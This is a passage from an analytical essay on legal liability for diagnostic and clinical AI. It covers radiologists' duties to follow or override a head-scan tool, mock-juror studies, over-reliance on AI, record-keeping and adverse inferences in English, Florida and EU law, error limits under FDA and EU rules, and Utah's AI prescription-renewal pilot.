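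A doctor also can't have a duty to follow a particular output unless they can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it. The head-scan tool might highlight the suspicious region, show how uncertain its finding is, and warn if the patient is unlike those in its training data.

The endorsement condition is persuasive, because one radiologist cannot audit a developer's data. The explanation condition is harder to defend. A highlighted region shows where the tool detected something, but not whether the tool was right. Doctors act on blood tests without being able to check how the machine produced the results, because other people have tested it. If a good trial showed that radiologists who rechecked every flagged scan missed far fewer bleeds, a patient whose radiologist ignored a flag could fairly say that the radiologist should have looked again, even without an explanation.

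Comparing the tool with the individual doctor also fits poorly with an objective standard of care, which makes no allowance for a below-average radiologist. A radiologist who claims to be better than the tool would need figures to prove it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gives more weight to the danger of not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists three examples from the Taskforce's Legal Statement: a radiologist who does not use an extremely effective, reasonably priced system for finding cancerous tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who fails to tell a client that AI could help search a large volume of documents. The Taskforce considers the question "no different from that which arises in respect of any other tool" and expects the answer to change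 as tools improve.

The two views overlap. Like Berz, the Taskforce does not treat accuracy as sufficient, and it also considers cost and what competent colleagues do. Both rely on *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, so a doctor can defend not using a tool if a responsible body of colleagues would support that choice and their reasons are logical. Berz also accepts that general professional use can take the place of formal endorsement. If most hospitals used the head-scan tool and one radiologist left it switched off, both Berz and the Taskforce would expect the radiologist to have a good reason.

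The Taskforce's approach and Berz may differ on a tool with excellent results but few users and no endorsement. Under the Taskforce's approach, a court could find that there was no logical reason not to use it, whereas Berz would let doctors wait. The Taskforce's approach protects patients sooner, but a judge must then assess evidence that NICE is better equipped to evaluate. In either case, the hospital is usually a more suitable defendant than the radiologist because hospitals decide which software to buy.

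### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In American cases, jurors may decide whether a radiologist was right to disagree with an AI system. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might decide in a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about one sued for missing a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case, assigned at random, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the percentage who sided with the plaintiff.

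| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and participants learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that a radiologist who missed a bleed had a weaker defence if an AI system had found it, but that an AI system that also missed it made no clear difference. Telling people the AI's error rates helped the radiologist whether the AI had been right or wrong, though less in the cancer case. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes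 mistakes.

The choice of error rate could mislead a jury. A tool that is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears can still miss many bleeds, because most head scans show no bleeding. In the invented hospital, a tool with that rate and 950 false alarms would miss about 86 of the 500 bleeds, or 17%. Jurors who heard the 17% figure might be less impressed that the tool had agreed with the radiologist. The false-alarm rate is relevant when a radiologist has overridden a flag, but as the earlier calculation showed, even a flag that is wrong two times in three can justify a further check.

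The team's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied the radiologist's behaviour. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

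Of the 142 participants who read the first version, 106 (about 75%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read the second, 74 (53%) did, close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's version without AI. The more lenient response is understandable, because a first reading without AI is some evidence that the radiologist exercised independent judgment. But after the second reading, the radiologist still disagreed with the tool and could have asked a colleague.

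Neither experiment can predict a real verdict, because each participant only read a short description of the case and answered a question about it. A real jury hears experts from both sides, debates the evidence, and must also decide whether the mistake caused the injury. If 53% of individuals favour the patient, that does not mean the patient wins 53% of trials.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants were told a radiologist must use the care and skill radiologists ordinarily use. They had to guess whether radiologists ordinarily read scans once or twice. The second experiment also did not test cases where the AI misses the bleed, and English judges, who decide negligence claims without a jury, may react differently. The results are more useful for comparing two versions of a case than for estimating anyone's chance of winning.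 Such comparisons can still matter in settlement talks, where most malpractice cases end, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

Experts seem to react to AI advice in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. An AI had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

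Americans rated the same dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. The ratings were 5.45 and 5.03 for the standard dose, and 5.16 and 4.74 for the unusual one. Among German physicians, the AI's support raised the rating of the unusual dose by about three-quarters of a point but had no clear effect on the rating of the standard dose. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

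These reactions give doctors a reason to agree with AI even when they think it is wrong. Penn State quotes Baird's warning that, for radiologists, "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". If radiologists at the invented hospital never dared to override the tool, 950 healthy people a year could face further scans or go without a drug they needed.

### Why human review is a weak safeguard

Having a person check every AI output, as hospitals and developers often promise in response to concerns about errors, works only if that person notices when the output is wrong. Sánchez describes a recent trial in which incorrect advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. In other experiments he reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that in his team's work, a mistaken AI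 result could make radiologists err on cases they had read correctly without AI.

Radiologists may also lose some of the skill that the check depends on. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Before the doctors used AI routinely, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so something else may explain the drop. Sánchez cautions that the evidence on over-reliance comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

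Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the trial shows that a person with the final decision can fail to use good advice from a system, as well as fail to correct bad advice.

At the invented hospital, radiologists who checked every cleared scan could catch 19 of the 25 bleeds the tool missed. But if they also wrongly dismissed 4% of the tool's 475 correct flags, they would miss 19 other bleeds, and the total number missed would stay the same. The hospital needs to measure both how many missed bleeds radiologists catch and how many correct flags they dismiss. It also needs to measure how accurately clinicians read scans when the tool abstains, because their accuracy may drop in those cases.

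A plausible remedy is to ask radiologists to record an opinion before they see the tool's output. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues expect this to reduce over-reliance and presumably improve accuracy, although it may take longer. Their experiment measured only mock jurors' opinions, so it did not test whether patients would be safer. A hospital could begin with scans where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those of stroke patients about to receive a clot-dissolving drug.

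Since over-reliance is foreseeable, a court should hesitate to put all the blame on the last person who looked at the scan. A hospital that gives a radiologist 20 seconds per scan has not arranged a real check, and neither has a developer whose display hides the original image behind a large green tick.

### Contracts that leave the decision to the clinic

Developers often state in their contracts that the clinician makes the final decision. Such a term helped the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), decided by the Supreme Court of Alabama. According to the opinion on Justia, HeartWise developed a heart-screening programme and licensed clinics to use it. Clinic staff ran the tests and entered the data, the software generated a report, and a physician used medical judgment to plan the treatment. Under the licence, the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting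 scans and making diagnoses. The court therefore held that HeartWise owed no duty of care on those matters, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

This is a fair division of responsibility if the clinic can make its own diagnosis. It is less fair when a developer sells a tool to save radiologists' time but writes the contract as if they will fully read every scan. In the invented hospital, fully reading all 10,000 scans would cost $1.5 million a year. The patient also never agreed to the contract. A ruling about who interprets the results need not excuse a developer that tested its software carelessly.

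English courts may take a different approach. Deka Chambers reports that the Taskforce's drafters think the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors and that those errors were likely to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. The three large bleeds were easy to see on the scans, but a radiologist who trusted the tool might not have looked closely enough to notice them. A court should treat such errors as hard to detect if the developer knew how radiologists used its product.

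The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, fears that clinicians could bear all the liability for a defective system. It argues that this could happen because the law does not clearly define AI systems as products, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The personal financial risk is smaller for NHS employees. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, says its indemnity covers staff who use AI to diagnose or treat NHS patients in the course of their employment, even if their employer has not approved that use. The indemnity does not pay for the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence.

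Court rulings on these questions may come slowly. NHS Resolution received a record 15,236 new clinical negligence claims in the year to March 2026, and Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines* reports that 84% of claims were resolved without court proceedings. If claims involving AI follow the same pattern, many disputes over whether a radiologist was right to follow or override a tool will end without a judge's ruling.

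## Keeping records, and what follows when they are missing

Whether a radiologist was right to follow or override the tool depends partly on what she saw on her screen. If the patient sues two years later, the radiologist is unlikely to remember it. The hospital and the developer can settle many such questions cheaply by keeping records. If they don't, a court has to decide which side the missing evidence should count against.

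### What to record

The developer makes the first group of records in the table before it sells the tool. Software can save most of the second group automatically. The third group is useful only if the hospital and the developer share it, because one hospital may see three unusual misses while the developer could see thirty.

| Stage | What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Intended purpose, and patients it excludes | Did the hospital use the tool as the developer intended? |
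| | Test results by patient group, type of bleed and scanner | Did the developer know of the weakness, or could it easily have found out? |
| | The threshold, who chose it, and the figures for the alternatives | Was the balance between misses and false alarms reasonable? |
| | Known failures, and whom the developer told | Should the hospital have taken extra care with this patient? |
| At each decision | Version of the tool | Which version should an engineer rerun? |
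| | The scan as the tool received it | Was the bleed visible, and was the file complete? |
| | Output and confidence | Would a lower threshold or a referral have caught the bleed? |
| | What the user saw | Did the display mislead the radiologist? |
| | What the user did, and why | Was it reasonable to follow or override the output? |
| Afterwards | Incidents and complaints, with dates | When did the hospital and the developer learn of the problem? |
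| | Corrections and updates | Could a fix have reached this patient in time? |

Every record needs a date, because a test report written after the injury does not prove what the developer knew at the time of sale.

The user's reasons are the hardest item to collect. Berz wants doctors to document how they came to accept, modify or set aside an AI system's output. Writing down reasons for all 10,000 scans would take a lot of time, and most of the notes would only record that the radiologist agreed. Reasons for dismissing a flag are more useful and would take much less time to record. On the earlier assumptions, radiologists dismiss about 960 flags a year, so at half a minute each the notes would take about eight hours a year.

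### A log entry for one missed bleed

Suppose the higher threshold is a score of 0.50 and the lower one is 0.40. A complete entry for one of the 15 bleeds with scores between them might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient and reason for scan | Aged 68; fall, headache, takes a blood thinner |
| Time | 14 March 2026, received 02:12, result 02:13 |
| Tool | Version 3.2, installed 9 February 2026 |
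| Input | 34 images, none missing, 5 mm apart, scanner B; original file saved |
| Score and threshold | 0.46; threshold 0.50 |
| Estimated chance of bleeding | 1.6% |
| Output | No bleeding; no warnings |
| What the radiologist saw | Green tick and "No bleeding found"; score hidden |
| What the radiologist did | Opened the scan for 11 seconds, agreed, signed the report at 02:31 |
| Reason given | "Nothing acute. Agree with AI." |
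| What happened next | Patient sent home at 03:10, collapsed on 15 March; second scan showed bleeding |
| Incident report | Hospital's safety team, 16 March; developer, 17 March |
| Correction | Threshold lowered to 0.40 on 1 June 2026 |

The score shows that the lower threshold would have caught this bleed. Of the 965 scans a year that score between the two thresholds, 15 contain bleeds, so the estimated chance of a bleed was about 1.6%. A full reading was worth its cost at any chance above 0.3%, but the radiologist could not have known that this scan was at five times that level. The patient's lawyers would therefore look first at whoever set the threshold and whoever designed the display.

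The entry also helps some of the defendants. The file was complete, so the hospital's network was not to blame, and the hospital told the developer within three days. The 11 seconds are harder to interpret, because they are too short for a full reading but may be enough for a quick look, and the log does not record where on the scan the radiologist was looking.

### When a log is not enough

A log records the tool's score but not the reason for it. To investigate the reason, an engineer has to rerun the tool, which requires version 3.2 and the software that prepared the images for it. If the developer has kept only the latest version and it catches the bleed, that proves little, because later training may have fixed the problem. The developer also needs to keep the original training data and code so that someone can test whether a better-trained tool would have caught the bleed.

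Chatbots are harder to investigate because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A transcript proves what one user read, but not how often other users would have read something similar. Suppose a model answers a question dangerously 2% of the time. An expert who asks it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer that reran the question ten times and got only safe answers could not fairly call the original answer a fluke.

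The expert also needs to recreate the conditions of the original conversation, including the developer's hidden instructions to the model, any information carried over from earlier chats, any documents the model retrieved, and the settings that control how random its answers are. Even then, a replay may not produce the same answer, because different computers can round the same calculation differently. The rate of dangerous answers over many runs is better evidence than a single replay.

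Unless OpenAI kept a working copy of GPT-4o, Scott Winters's lawyers cannot measure how often it told people with his symptoms to rest at home. Developers could keep a sealed copy of every version they release and let a court's expert run it. Storing the files is cheap, but keeping old software working costs more.

### Adverse inference in England

In England the patient still has to prove breach and causation when records are missing. But the court may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Berz connects this to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith never produced them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

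Two modern cases show when a court may draw the inference. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence about the noise more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the defendant had no duty to preserve the missing log of calls, and the court refused to draw the inference the claimant wanted.

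Berz derives two questions for AI from these cases: whether the evidence is missing because somebody broke a duty, and whether that duty was meant to protect people who would need this kind of information. A law that requires logs makes the inference much easier to draw, but Berz does not think such a law is essential, since doctors already have professional duties to keep records.

Suppose the hospital had deleted the score of 0.46 and replaced version 3.2, so that nobody could recover the score. The patient claims that it was just below the threshold. That is true of 15 of the 25 missed bleeds, so the claim is 60% likely on the statistics alone, but English judges are wary of deciding an individual case on figures for a group. The deletion gives the court a further reason to accept the claim. It would not justify concluding that the developer trained the tool badly, because the score has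 little bearing on that. It would also be unfair to hold the deletion against the developer if the hospital was responsible for it.

### The Florida presumption

Florida goes further and can make the defendant prove that it was careful. The rule comes from the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987). Gregoria Valcin had a sterilisation operation at a public hospital. Eighteen months later, a pregnancy outside the womb ruptured and nearly killed her. The surgeon's record of the operation was missing or inadequate, and her only medical witness could not say whether the surgeon had been careless. The trial judge ruled for the hospital without a trial.

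An appeal court revived the claim and created two presumptions. If the hospital could show that it had not lost the record deliberately, courts would presume negligence unless the hospital disproved it. If the hospital had lost the record deliberately, it would automatically lose the case. The Supreme Court struck down the automatic rule because it gave the hospital no chance to defend itself. The rule was also unnecessary, since judges have other sanctions for deliberate destruction and jurors can draw their own conclusions.

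The court kept the other presumption but limited it to cases where essential medical records are missing or inadequate because of the defendant's negligence. The plaintiff must first show that the problem with the records hinders her from making her case.

The judges then had to choose how strong the presumption should be. A weaker presumption would end as soon as the hospital offered credible evidence of care. The surgeon's own selective memories might be enough, and Valcin would be no better off. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the hospital, so that a jury decides whether the hospital has shown that the surgeon was careful. The court admitted that a missing note is not, logically, much evidence of a careless operation. The rule is meant to put the parties on an equal footing and to encourage surgeons to write proper notes.

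The Florida Supreme Court has since updated the state's standard jury instructions to reflect the decision. The presumption remains an exception, because a Florida statute provides that a medical injury alone creates no inference or presumption of negligence.

The patient with the missed bleed might be able to use this rule. The court remarked that a missing surgical note will not necessarily matter when the complaint is a failure to diagnose. But that remark should not exclude a missing log in an AI case, where the log serves the same purpose as the surgical note. A judge would first have to accept that the log is an essential medical record, and the patient would then have to show which part of her claim the gap hinders. If the scan survives, experts can still judge whether a radiologist should have seen the bleed. But if she claims that the display misled the radiologist, there may be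 no other reliable evidence of what was on the screen.

### Disclosure and presumed defects in the EU

The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products, including software. It mainly helps the patient with claims against the developer and leaves negligence claims against the hospital or the radiologist to national law.

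Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a developer could not simply hand over a million lines of raw logs. Defendants can ask for evidence from claimants on similar terms.

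Under Article 10 the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of this in five situations. The developer can rebut each presumption.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | Head-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | It withholds its test results for small bleeds |
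| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | It lacks a legally required warning about incomplete scans |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | It reports "no bleeding" on a scan that it failed to load |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | It cannot detect two-sided bleeds, and a patient with one suffers brain damage |
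| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain the low score, but the tool often misses similar bleeds |

The third presumption resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. The first is weak when a developer never kept a log, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and the developer has nothing to disclose. The patient might then argue that the lack of a log made proof excessively difficult, but would still need other evidence that a defect was likely. The Florida rule is more generous here because it applies to records that were never made as well as to lost ones.

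The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and many will probably be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Covington's tracker (2025), last updated in August 2026, lists the same three states as having adopted their laws.

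Germany's parliament then passed a bill in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the new rules to cover apps and AI from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by the deadline, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

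A directive binds governments, not private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to sue the developer under the old law. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make that presumption easier to invoke.

No equivalent EU law covers claims based on fault. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in such claims. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over bringing AI liability rules back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with one of them, Brando Benifei, who discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left.

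### Record-keeping under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates duties to keep records, which should make it easier for courts to draw conclusions when records are missing. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic AI falls into this group, but the rules for these devices have not yet taken effect.

Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Berz notes that the documentation must explain the system's general logic, its algorithms and the main design decisions. The Act also requires test reports and accuracy figures for specific groups of people. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.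 Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which must also monitor how the system works.

The AI Act requires records to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. That minimum is far too short for a negligence claim. Valcin's injury came 18 months after her operation. The Product Liability Directive gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The general limit is ten years from the product's release, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Ten years would be a more sensible period for a diagnostic tool, and the AI Act already requires developers to keep technical documentation that long.

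The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. It lists specific items for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but not for diagnostic tools. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 12 and still have no record of what the radiologist saw.

Berz argues that if a company breaks these duties, patients should not suffer for the resulting lack of proof. Berz cites the European Court of Justice's *Sanofi Pasteur* ruling (2017), which let national courts rely on circumstantial evidence that a vaccine was defective.

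### Why liability can discourage investigation

Penalties for missing records do little about tests that nobody ran. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued gives developers a reason not to test. A company that finds a weakness creates evidence that its product can cause harm and that the company knew it, which may expose it to punitive damages. The company could cite its tests as proof of reasonable care, but it may decide that not testing carries less legal risk.

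This could happen with the head-scan tool, which misses 30 two-sided bleeds a year at ten hospitals, each causing $50,000 of harm. If the developer never examines the problem, perhaps 5% of these patients can prove their claims, and it pays $75,000 a year in damages. If it investigates and spends $200,000 on retraining, the number of misses falls to 15. But suppose its own report doubles the remaining patients' chance of winning, to 10%. Retraining would then spare patients $750,000 of harm a year, but the developer would still pay $75,000 a year in damages.

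The same incentive can affect how a company releases a general-purpose model. If users reach the model through the company's servers, the company can log what they do, but if they download it, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty rewards the riskier kind of release. A jury can at least hold that choice against the developer under negligence law, but not under strict liability, which also makes evidence that the product caused harm even more costly to the company.

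Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test their products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers are more exposed to the temptation because they have no comparable regulator. This point applies better to chatbots than to head-scan tools, which medical device regulators already oversee.

Among other remedies, Ramakrishnan suggests an extra penalty for a developer that loses a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, patients win an average of 1.5 claims a year, so the penalty would have to exceed $133,000 per claim, on top of the $50,000 in compensation, for retraining to pay for itself within a year. If only 1% of patients could prove their claims, the penalty would have to exceed $667,000. Because the penalty depends on a successful lawsuit, it is least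 effective when evidence is scarce, which is the situation it is supposed to correct.

Another suggestion is to penalise developers that harm someone without having hired credible independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired them could be personally liable. Outsiders have less reason to avoid bad news, provided the developer cannot punish them by withdrawing their access. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully counteract the incentive, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs and have independent parties check that they do. That seems right, because a duty to test applies whether or not a patient sues.

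A third approach is to protect internal safety reviews from use in lawsuits. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act gives American hospitals some of this protection by letting them share reports confidentially with patient safety organisations. But a company may try to use such protection to hide ordinary evidence. Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents* describes a dispute in which a hospital gave the plaintiff two reports about her case but withheld others because it had sent them to a patient safety organisation. The court ruled in 2017 that the Act did not protect records of adverse incidents that Florida law required the hospital to keep.

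A similar but narrow protection for AI developers could cover their staff's analysis of an error but not the logs, test results or incident reports behind it. The head-scan developer would then have to hand over the results of the test in which its tool missed 12 of 40 two-sided bleeds, but not its engineers' later discussion of the cause. The patient's expert could use those results to count the missed two-sided bleeds, which nobody at the company had done.

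## Setting error limits in advance and monitoring them

A duty to test a tool before anyone is hurt does little good unless someone has decided what result the tool must achieve. Courts usually set that standard after an injury, one case at a time. A regulator can set it earlier by specifying what the tool is for, which errors count, how many are acceptable, and what happens when there are more.

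### Writing the rule

For the head-scan tool, such a rule might look like this.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Report bleeding inside the skull on CT scans of adults |
| Error measure | Bleeds that the tool cleared and a later scan or autopsy confirmed within 30 days; false alarms count separately |
| Overall limit | Misses at most 5% of bleeds and flags at most 10% of healthy scans |
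| Limit by group | Misses at most 8% of bleeds in any age group or on any scanner |
| Route to a person | A radiologist fully reads any scan that the tool cannot process or that a doctor queries |
| Suspension | Radiologists fully read every scan if an alarm sounds and nobody can explain it within a week |

The choice of error measure matters as much as the numerical limit. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, warn that a system can have high overall accuracy and still fail in the cases that matter most. Granstedt and colleagues recommend testing on images labelled by following up the patients. If the label is only a radiologist's reading on the day, a bleed that both the radiologist and the tool missed counts as a correct answer.

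The group limit exposes failures that don't show up in the overall error rate. In the earlier example, the tool would meet the overall limit exactly but miss 13 in 100 bleeds among patients over 80, far more than the group limit allows.

Suppose the regulator chose the 5% limit because every vendor could already meet it. Copying the performance of unaided radiologists would have given a limit of 8%, and using what the lower threshold could achieve with little downside would have given 2%. Setting a standard by what vendors can already meet is common, and it will cause trouble later.

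The rule must also allow for chance. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% that is tested on 500 bleeds a year would miss more than 25 of them in over 40% of years, and suspending it each time would punish bad luck. A yearly trigger of 34 misses would suspend such a tool in only about one year in 20, but it would also be slow to detect a tool that had become slightly worse.

### What the FDA and the EU require

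The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no general error limit for AI-enabled devices and expects developers to justify their own figures for the task. Its public summaries for several tools that flag bleeding on head scans describe tests against a goal of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. At that sensitivity, the invented hospital's tool could miss 100 bleeds a year. The goal applies to a test before sale and does not limit errors in use.

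In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance in which it asks developers for results by patient subgroup and encourages them to plan to monitor performance after sale. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, first issued in final form in December 2024, covers updates. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that once the FDA has authorised such a plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The plan must describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely risks and benefits.

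The head-scan developer could have used a plan like this for its problem with two-sided bleeds. The plan might let it retrain the tool and release the new version if the miss rate on two-sided bleeds fell below 15% and the rate on other bleeds did not rise. A developer that already has permission for a fix would also have less excuse for delay, because it can't count the time and cost of a new application as part of the burden in Hand's formula.

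Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state that level and how the developer measured it. Article 15 doesn't set a number, but Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Each developer must therefore choose its own number, and a hospital using the system can at least hold the developer to the accuracy stated in the instructions.

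These duties do not yet apply to diagnostic devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in products such as medical devices, and 2 August 2026 for most other high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones those dates to 2 August 2028 and 2 December 2027 respectively.

### Utah's prescription trial

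Utah has gone further than the FDA or the EU in putting numbers on how an AI system performs in practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company and monitor the results. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

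The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the safeguards. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is too complex. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any time.

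Under the plan, physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first step, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so that each group of medications must reach 250 prescriptions separately.

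The trial has therefore been less autonomous than its reputation suggests. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in its first phase seven months after it began. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the Office.

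Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds it must meet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set thresholds in two later kinds of agreement. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, the required rate of physician agreement with the AI is more than 98% for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000. Systems that diagnose and treat a narrow set of conditions, such as mild acne, must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", the warning signs that require the system to hand over to a person.

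These numerical limits are looser than they look. Physicians can disagree with Legion on up to four of its first 250 requests, so a system with which they disagreed 3% of the time in the long run would still pass about once in eight attempts. How strict the rule on hard stops is depends on how many hard stops the test cases contain. If there are only 20, a system that overlooks one in ten has a 12% chance of catching them all.

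A physician's agreement also doesn't prove that a renewal was right, since a physician who reviews hundreds of sensible renewals may approve a bad one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* addresses part of this problem by asking companies to report how often physicians disagree with each other, for comparison.

Doctronic's early results depend heavily on what is counted. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the proposal attached to the agreement, that figure refers to treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, and the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of them. In the first five months of the Utah trial, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. They asked for more information about the rest, and a second physician then reviewed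 those cases. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure to 97%.

Neither 91% nor 97% appears to meet Legion's limit. The second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. A fairer review would include a sample of those.

Physicians judged 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients who are running out of medicine, but the earlier reviews would no longer be good evidence of the system's safety, because they assessed the stricter version.

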